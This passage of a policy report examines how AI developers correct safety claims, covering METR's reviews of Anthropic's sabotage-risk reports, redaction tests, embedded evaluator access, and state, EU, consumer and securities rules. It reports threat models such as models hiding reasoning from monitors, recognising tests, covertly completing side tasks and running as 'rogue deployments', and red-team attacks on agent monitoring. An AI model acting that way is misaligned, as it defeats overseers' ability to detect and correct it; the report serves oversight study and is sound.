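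The effect of a critic's standing is harder to separate from that of publicity, because well-known people have larger audiences. Criticism from former staff may carry extra weight because they know how the company works, and Anthropic's quick reply over Fable fits this. But LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is not known to have obtained a correction, perhaps because Llama 4 was nine months old by then and few customers still cared about its scores. Criticism from rivals' staff is easy to dismiss as self-interested, though xAI's critics were right that the card was missing.

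Six cases are far too few to separate these four influences, and they are not a fair sample. Most became known because journalists or prominent researchers took them up. If a company quietly fixed a problem after receiving an email, there would be no public record of it, and a critic who turned out to be wrong would attract less attention. No company in the six cases rebutted a criticism with published evidence, but this doesn't show that such rebuttals are rare. Anthropic accounts for half of the cases partly because it publishes very long documents, which give critics more to find.

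Researchers could run an experiment to test whether publicity makes companies more likely to correct errors. They could collect 40 confirmed errors of similar seriousness from several companies' documents, choose 20 at random to report to the companies by private email, and publish the other 20. If the companies fixed 15 of the published errors within a month but only 5 of those reported privately, publicity would be the likely reason, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

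## Review by outside evaluators

Most critics see only what a company publishes. Outside evaluators sometimes see more, such as an unredacted report, an unreleased model or internal data, and in exchange they accept limits on what they may publish. METR, the nonprofit whose questions exposed the miscommunication over Opus 4's reasoning, has repeatedly worked under such limits and describes its terms in detail. Its reviews of Anthropic show which errors an outsider can get a company to fix, and how much of this the public sees.

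### Three ways to review a company

An evaluator can review the company's own argument and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This catches leaps in reasoning and overstated results, but the evaluator has to rely on the company's facts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, for example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the company's newer models.

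Outside evaluators can show that the facts in a safety claim are wrong by running the model on new tasks or trying to defeat a safeguard. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment. It also describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI later that year, also successfully. Such tests reveal little about how a company trained a model. Anyone can publish tests of a model that is on public sale, but testing an unreleased model or an internal system requires the company's agreement, and the company can attach conditions.

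An evaluator who works inside the company with nearly an employee's access can question staff, compare private documents with public ones and look for evidence that the company did not offer. This is the best way to discover that a company has left something out. But most of what the evaluator reads is confidential, so the company can redact much of what the evaluator learns. The public may therefore get a better-informed verdict but have less evidence to check it against.

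### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low. Anthropic gave METR a draft on 20 August 2025, more than two months before publishing the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that its written reasoning was not misleading. When METR asked for details, one of Anthropic's answers, about training pressure on the reasoning, turned out to be too reassuring, and Anthropic revised its report. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before publishing. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee can't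 confirm much about a company of Anthropic's size.

METR grades the issues it finds as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it. METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of the pilot review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published version. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original issues.

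Three significant issues remained. METR thought the model might have learned not to write down reasoning about bad goals, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be too complex for the model. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

Anthropic made these revisions before publication, the best time to fix an error, so it didn't need to issue a correction. As a result, readers know about the improvement mainly from a footnote in METR's review, which gives the number of earlier issues but doesn't list them.

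### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic planned to remove passages from the pilot report and asked METR to comment publicly on them. METR judged the passages by four tests, and used the same tests for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March.

*Scope* is how much and what kind of information the company removed. The pilot redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters data, trains models and distinguishes one generation from the next, as well as the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR could confirm this because it had both versions, whereas an ordinary reader could not detect an unmarked cut.

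*Justification* is whether the company gave the true reason for a redaction. Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic should have mentioned operational security when explaining a redaction made for "public safety reasons".

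*Balance* is whether the company's legitimate interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing. METR thought it did in all five cases, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

*Materiality* is whether the missing text affects the reviewer's disagreements with the report. In the pilot, the only material redactions concerned the increase in computing and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Anthropic instead said in the final report that it had shared those details with METR, and METR accepted this as appropriate. The redactions in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on METR's conclusions.

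A redaction can pass the other tests and still be material. A company might have a good reason to remove a real trade secret and label the removal honestly, but the secret might also be the main evidence for its safety claim. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgment of that evidence. The tests also apply only to text that the company wrote and then removed. METR did not assess whether the Opus 4.6 report should have included the other facts that Anthropic shared in private messages.

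### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was already public when METR reviewed it, so any fix would change a published claim. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic replied with a revised report on 3 March. On 12 March METR published a separate review of each version, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

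The pair works like a changelog kept by the reviewer. After the revision, METR dropped nine entries:

| METR's complaint about the February version | Severity |
|---|---|
| The argument assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, though earlier or other training could also produce them | Significant |
| The report did not say clearly which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a form that somebody could test | Significant |
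| It said no known misbehaviour involved hiding things from a monitor, though the model often made excuses for incomplete work | Minor |
| It compared the model's access to that of one human insider, though a model may have many more ways to find a weakness | Minor |
| It assumed people would notice harmful information spreading between copies of the model, but its reasoning did not hold for copies outside Anthropic | Minor |
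| It ran together two claims: that people would catch a large spread, and that an uncaught one would not be catastrophic | Minor |
| It did not explain why poisoned training data would have little effect | Minor |
| It did not explain why misalignment that spreads itself would be unlikely and ineffective | Minor |
| It left out the model's result on a test of rare, deliberate failures | Already settled privately; Anthropic then added information |

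METR quotes the old passages but not the new ones, so the list doesn't show whether Anthropic answered a complaint by adding evidence, narrowing the claim or deleting it, except in the last entry.

By a count of the entries, significant issues fell from eight to six and minor ones from 15 to nine. Three of the six concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR thought that the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios, that other misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed, and that the evidence together did not strongly support the claim. Anthropic also lacked direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing its reasoning. Its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, but it had not listed that condition. For three of the eight ways a model might commit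 sabotage, it relied on alignment tests that METR considered too insensitive.

One of the surviving minor issues concerns Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. The reported score made the model look more dangerous, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to leave it uncorrected. Yet METR's review of the March version still quotes the original passage, so people who read the report without the review may not have learned about the problem.

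METR also withdrew or softened a few complaints after receiving private answers, without any change to the report. For example, METR had wanted an explanation of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. It dropped the point after Anthropic gave one privately, but readers of the report still don't have that explanation.

METR expected Anthropic to update the public report with content like that of the March version, and promised another review if other changes affected METR's opinions. METR's list of updates includes no further review, which could mean that Anthropic's update matched the March version or that Anthropic never updated the report. METR's second review is therefore evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to change in a draft, but not of what it later published.

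### The section on automated research

METR's next review, published on 8 May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools.

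Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold, but five had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and told METR that one had never directly answered the question. The survey had therefore produced only 15 negative answers, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* again has two versions, one for the report as it stood on 27 April and one that takes into account the changes METR expected.

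| METR's complaint | Severity | In the version METR expected |
|---|---|---|
| A missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Fixed |
| The report omitted "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools | Minor | Fixed |
| The lowest possible answer covered every chance below 50% | Significant | Unchanged |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant | Unchanged |
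| Anthropic did not argue for its assumption that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Unchanged |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant | Unchanged |
| Contacting only the staff with worrying answers might have pressed them to change | Minor | Unchanged |
| The title and wording of the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Unchanged |
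| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Unchanged |

The missing word matters a little because a model that could not replace a researcher after modest improvements might do so after large ones. Each fix only required editing a sentence. To deal with the rest, Anthropic would have had to run a better survey or make a stronger argument.

The 50% limit was probably the worst flaw. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, which is far from "very low", they would all have chosen the most reassuring answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result.

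METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made the claim in February. A company can therefore publish a claim that turns out to be right without having had enough evidence for it, and a record of corrections alone would not show this.

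METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in this case too. It had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, but the report still contained the miscount on 27 April. The reviews again do not show whether Anthropic later made the change.

### Inside Anthropic

In its most ambitious project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

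METR published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR drew on Anthropic's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

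When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. But METR was very unsure of this share and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

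METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers can check little of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

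Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is a better reason than embarrassment. Rivals could have copied Anthropic's methods if the report had explained how it doubled its pace, so people worried about the speed of AI development have reason to welcome the redactions. But the redactions clearly fail the materiality test, unlike most of those in the earlier reports. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Other experts, who might have read the evidence differently, could not see it.

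### The August statement

Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

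METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If the estimate is 1.97 and its typical error is 0.3, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not to nearly zero. The public sentence therefore gave a fair account of the company's best guess but conveyed its confidence poorly. Anthropic had already written the qualification this sentence needed, but included it only in the private version.

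The difference also bears on Anthropic's safety rules. On the same day as its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold already.

An outsider with only the public report could not have found this discrepancy. Finding it is the clearest benefit so far of letting evaluators see both versions. Its publication also counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company could redact any non-public information and apparently let METR quote its private wording despite the awkward comparison.

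### Who controls publication

| Arrangement | What the company could remove | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review of Anthropic, October 2025 | Confidential information | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Reviews of Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Sensitive information | Anthropic could veto the whole review |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Non-public evidence | Companies had no editorial control |
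| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | METR could disclose whether the redactions mattered |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 | Narrowly defined information | No veto |
| OpenAI's terms for four assessors, November 2026 | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic's veto over METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 had limited power because METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR only reworded one minor issue in March to reveal less about training, and changed nothing in May. A veto can still influence a reviewer even if it is never used, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

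METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to that. According to the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. xAI did not participate. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

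METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts METR's conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Unless the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The four companies thus accepted an unwelcome finding with much less evidence hidden than in November. A joint report may have made that easier, because no company faced the bad news alone.

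*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff continuing access to its internal systems, much like that of employees. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, said that six METR staff would have this access and compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR had begun its research assessment two months before the announcement, so the heavy redactions in November are imperfect evidence of how the new terms work. They do show how much "information that would help competitors" can cover, even if the company defines it carefully.

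OpenAI described its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. With four assessors, OpenAI is less able to rely on the goodwill of one, and they may disagree in useful ways. But all four could miss an error outside their scopes that someone with broad access might find. The right to ask for a delay in publication also needs a limit, because a late finding may concern a model that few people still use.

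### Can METR check Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this kind of access in a September 2026 essay and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Within days, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

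The complaint that METR is too close to AI companies starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants.

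METR can reply that it does not depend on Anthropic's money. It took no payment for the research assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A better defence is that in May, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, METR published its judgement that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have done so.

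A sceptic could answer that METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict of low risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. The risk may have been low each time, but a friendly reviewer would have reached the same verdicts. Friendship can also bias a reviewer who takes no money from the company. METR could address that part of the objection by keeping staff with close personal ties to a company off its reviews and saying so publicly.

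The staffing figures support Gyges. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is very little for a company that trains several models a year. Even six permanent evaluators could read only a tiny part of what Anthropic produces. Still, a small team can find common faults by sampling. Redwood argued that 100 random examples would probably have exposed Anthropic's largest grading error, and a single METR employee found weaknesses in the company's monitoring in three weeks. Six people are much more likely to miss rare faults and faults that nobody thinks to look for.

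The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave. The best reply is that doing so would be embarrassing after Amodei's public promise, particularly if METR had just found a problem. But even if Anthropic never does it, the possibility could lead an evaluator who values access to soften a criticism. METR's new funding does not help here, since donors cannot buy it access to Anthropic's internal data. Only a legal right of entry, which compulsory audits might provide, would remove the problem.

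The comparison with banks would still be weak if METR were larger and fully independent, because bank examiners can check a bank's books against detailed rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. On this view, evaluators mostly rely on judgement, and the field cannot develop better standards unless other researchers can see the evidence behind those judgements.

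That argument counts against the November redactions even if METR's conclusions were right. A partial remedy would be to let a second group with no ties to METR or Anthropic read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own estimate. If METR estimated 2 and the second group estimated 1.3, the public would learn how much the estimate depends on judgement without learning Anthropic's methods.

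## Legal duties not to mislead

METR could tell Anthropic that a passage was too reassuring, but could not punish the company for leaving it in. Governments can, and several have recently written rules about what AI companies may claim. Most of these rules penalise a company for making a false claim, but few clearly require it to correct an honest claim that it later finds to be wrong.

### Three state laws

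California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level only very large models reach. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law bars these companies from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

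The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. The ban probably covers a refusal rate for nerve-agent requests, but almost certainly not the hallucination rates that OpenAI changed on the Astra launch page.

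The ban also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that published a 98% refusal rate without checking how its scoring program treated blank answers might not qualify, because a court could find the claim honest but unreasonable.

Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a large developer that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The section sets no fine for smaller developers, although the ban covers them too. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while debating the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million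 about every eight minutes, and a public finding that it had misled people would hurt it far more than the fine.

SB 53 contains no general duty to correct. A large developer must publish material changes to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, which it can do in the system card. But the law doesn't require it to amend an earlier card when staff find an error. A prosecutor could argue that a company repeats a false figure every day it leaves the figure online. The company would reply that it made the statement once, in good faith. Repeating the figure in a new document after discovering the error would be much harder to defend.

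Incident reporting doesn't fill this gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A wrong number in a system card is not an incident, and accidental grading of a model's reasoning probably isn't either. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may" file an amended report. The public cannot get these reports through records requests and will see only anonymised annual summaries.

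New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act includes a similar ban on misleading statements about a company's framework, with the same good-faith exception. Incident reports are due sooner, within 72 hours, and go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

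Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the same fines as New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and private citizens can't sue under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

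Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that a company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit.

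Since the law bans misleading statements, an auditor who checks compliance with all of it should also check whether the company's claims about catastrophic risk were accurate. A cautious auditor might only check that the company has a procedure for approving those claims, and would then probably miss a scoring bug that checking their accuracy could catch.

### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest to imposing a duty to correct. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

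Companies that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a model report, which describes their tests and justifies accepting the remaining risk. They promise to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, whether an error in the original report or new evidence. They must complete the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. For their most capable models, they generally have to provide an update at least every six months.

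The public may not see any of this, because signatories publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore have the right figure while the company's website still shows the wrong one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
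| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Duty to correct an old safety report | None stated | None known | None known | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

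For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission would probably reserve a fine that large for serious or repeated breaches.

### Deception under consumer law

American consumer law is much older than these statutes and covers many more claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

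The consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim, such as the 98% figure, before publishing it. Brinsa suggests that words such as "sandboxed" or "monitored" may be harmless in some contexts but a testable promise in others, such as when a salesperson tells a business customer that the company's agents run in contained environments.

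A launch page aimed at customers falls more clearly under these rules than a 300-page system card written largely for specialists. A company might argue that no ordinary consumer reads the card, but this argument weakens once its sales staff quote the card's figures.

The FTC can also pursue unfair practices that mislead nobody. It must then show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop rather than a fine. Breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

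### The FTC's demands and the states' lawsuits

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Brinsa reports that officials said the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July.

Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the FTC sent demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. With both marketing materials and incident records, the agency can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands,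 but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. By early October, it also had not said whether it was looking for deception, unfairness or both.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court treated each misled customer as a separate violation, penalties for 100,000 customers could reach $1 billion.

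After the Hugging Face hack, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman that they intended to take decisive action. The Alabama Attorney General then opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

In mid-October, at least eight states were suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

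This last allegation comes closest to a dispute over published safety claims. It may be hard to prove, because "adequate" has no agreed meaning. The states would have a stronger case if they could cite a specific statement that OpenAI's own records contradict. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It also said that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July hack. All the incidents in the complaints may have happened before OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers in August, though the states doubt that this version is much safer.

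No court is known to have ruled on these allegations, so it remains unproven that OpenAI deceived anyone. The allegations do indicate which internal documents a company may have to hand over. If Florida proves that managers suppressed warnings, OpenAI could hardly argue that it made the related claims in good faith.

### What a company owes its investors

Securities law, which protects people who buy shares, has the most developed rules on correcting old statements. Under this law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The facts that matter to investors can differ from those that matter for safety. A flaw in a biology test could change a safety researcher's view of a model without changing its expected sales, while a slightly worse coding score might lower expected sales without changing the researcher's view.

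A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, usually on a form called an S-1. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it takes effect, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone intended to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, which gives them a reason to question safety claims before the sale.

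Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, also covers public statements outside securities filings, possibly including a system card that investors rely on. But investors who sue must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that saying nothing does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), though a half-truth can.

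Calling a risk rating an opinion doesn't fully protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the statement omits important facts about how the company formed that opinion. If a company wrote "we believe the risk of misuse is low" in its registration statement without disclosing that it knew its only test was broken, it could be liable even if its executives believed the rating.

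Several courts have recognised a duty to correct a material statement that was false from the start, once the company discovers the error. Courts disagree about whether a company must also update a statement that was true when made but that later events made misleading. The federal appeals court in Chicago has rejected a duty to update, while those in New York and Philadelphia have accepted a narrow one, mainly for statements about the future. The duty to correct would cover a miscount of how often a model refuses harmful requests, but only the disputed duty to update could cover an accurate refusal rate that attackers later reduced.

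A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows how the duty not to mislead investors can apply to a safety problem. In 2018, Google discovered a bug that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet did not mention the bug in its next quarterly reports and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, an appeals court let shareholders sue, reasoning that a warning that something could happen may mislead people if that thing has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing.

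### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). The public version appeared on 26 October. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to the chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic tells investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The company also says that models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

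After the Alphabet case, the word "may" in Anthropic's warning matters, because the warning would be open to the same criticism if the company's ability to measure alignment had already declined when it filed. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company can do this even in a very long filing, because lawyers have good reason to list every possible risk but little reason to rank them.

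The State of AI, an online publication, argues that warnings about catastrophe used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that the company is legally liable for the warnings it makes in a prospectus. Investors can now compare Anthropic's risk reports with the fixed text of the prospectus. If the company calls a risk "low" in one and describes it as more worrying in the other, it will have to explain the difference.

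### An error found after three weeks

Suppose the developer of the invented model publishes its system card on 12 April 2027, and on 3 May its own staff find that the 98% refusal rate in the card should have been 89%. The company is a large developer, has signed the European code and sells to American consumers.

| Rule | What the company has to do | For whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, false statements | Stop repeating the 98%; no clear duty to amend the card | The public | From 3 May |
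| State AI laws, incidents | Nothing, unless the model has caused serious harm | State agencies | If it had: 6 May in New York and Illinois, 18 May in California |
| European code | Update the model report | AI Office | A reasonable time, then five business days |
| Consumer law | Stop using the figure to sell the model, and correct it where customers still see it | Customers | No fixed date, but the legal risk grows with delay |
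| Securities law, shares already listed | Correct the claim if it matters to investors | Investors | Promptly |
| Securities law, first sale of shares | Amend the filing if the error makes it materially misleading | Buyers of the shares | Before the sale |

If the company adds a filter that counts as a substantial modification, the state laws also require it to issue a new transparency report by the time it releases the changed model.

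None of these rules clearly requires the company to add a dated note to the card with the old and new figures. The company could take the claim off its sales pages, tell the AI Office and decide that the error is too small to matter to investors, and a researcher who relied on the April card might never find out about it.

The duties would be even weaker if the 98% figure had been right in April and attackers had found a way around the safeguard in July. The European code would require an update if the risk had become materially less acceptable. American securities law might not require one, depending on the court. The company would also need to stop presenting the April result as describing the current model.

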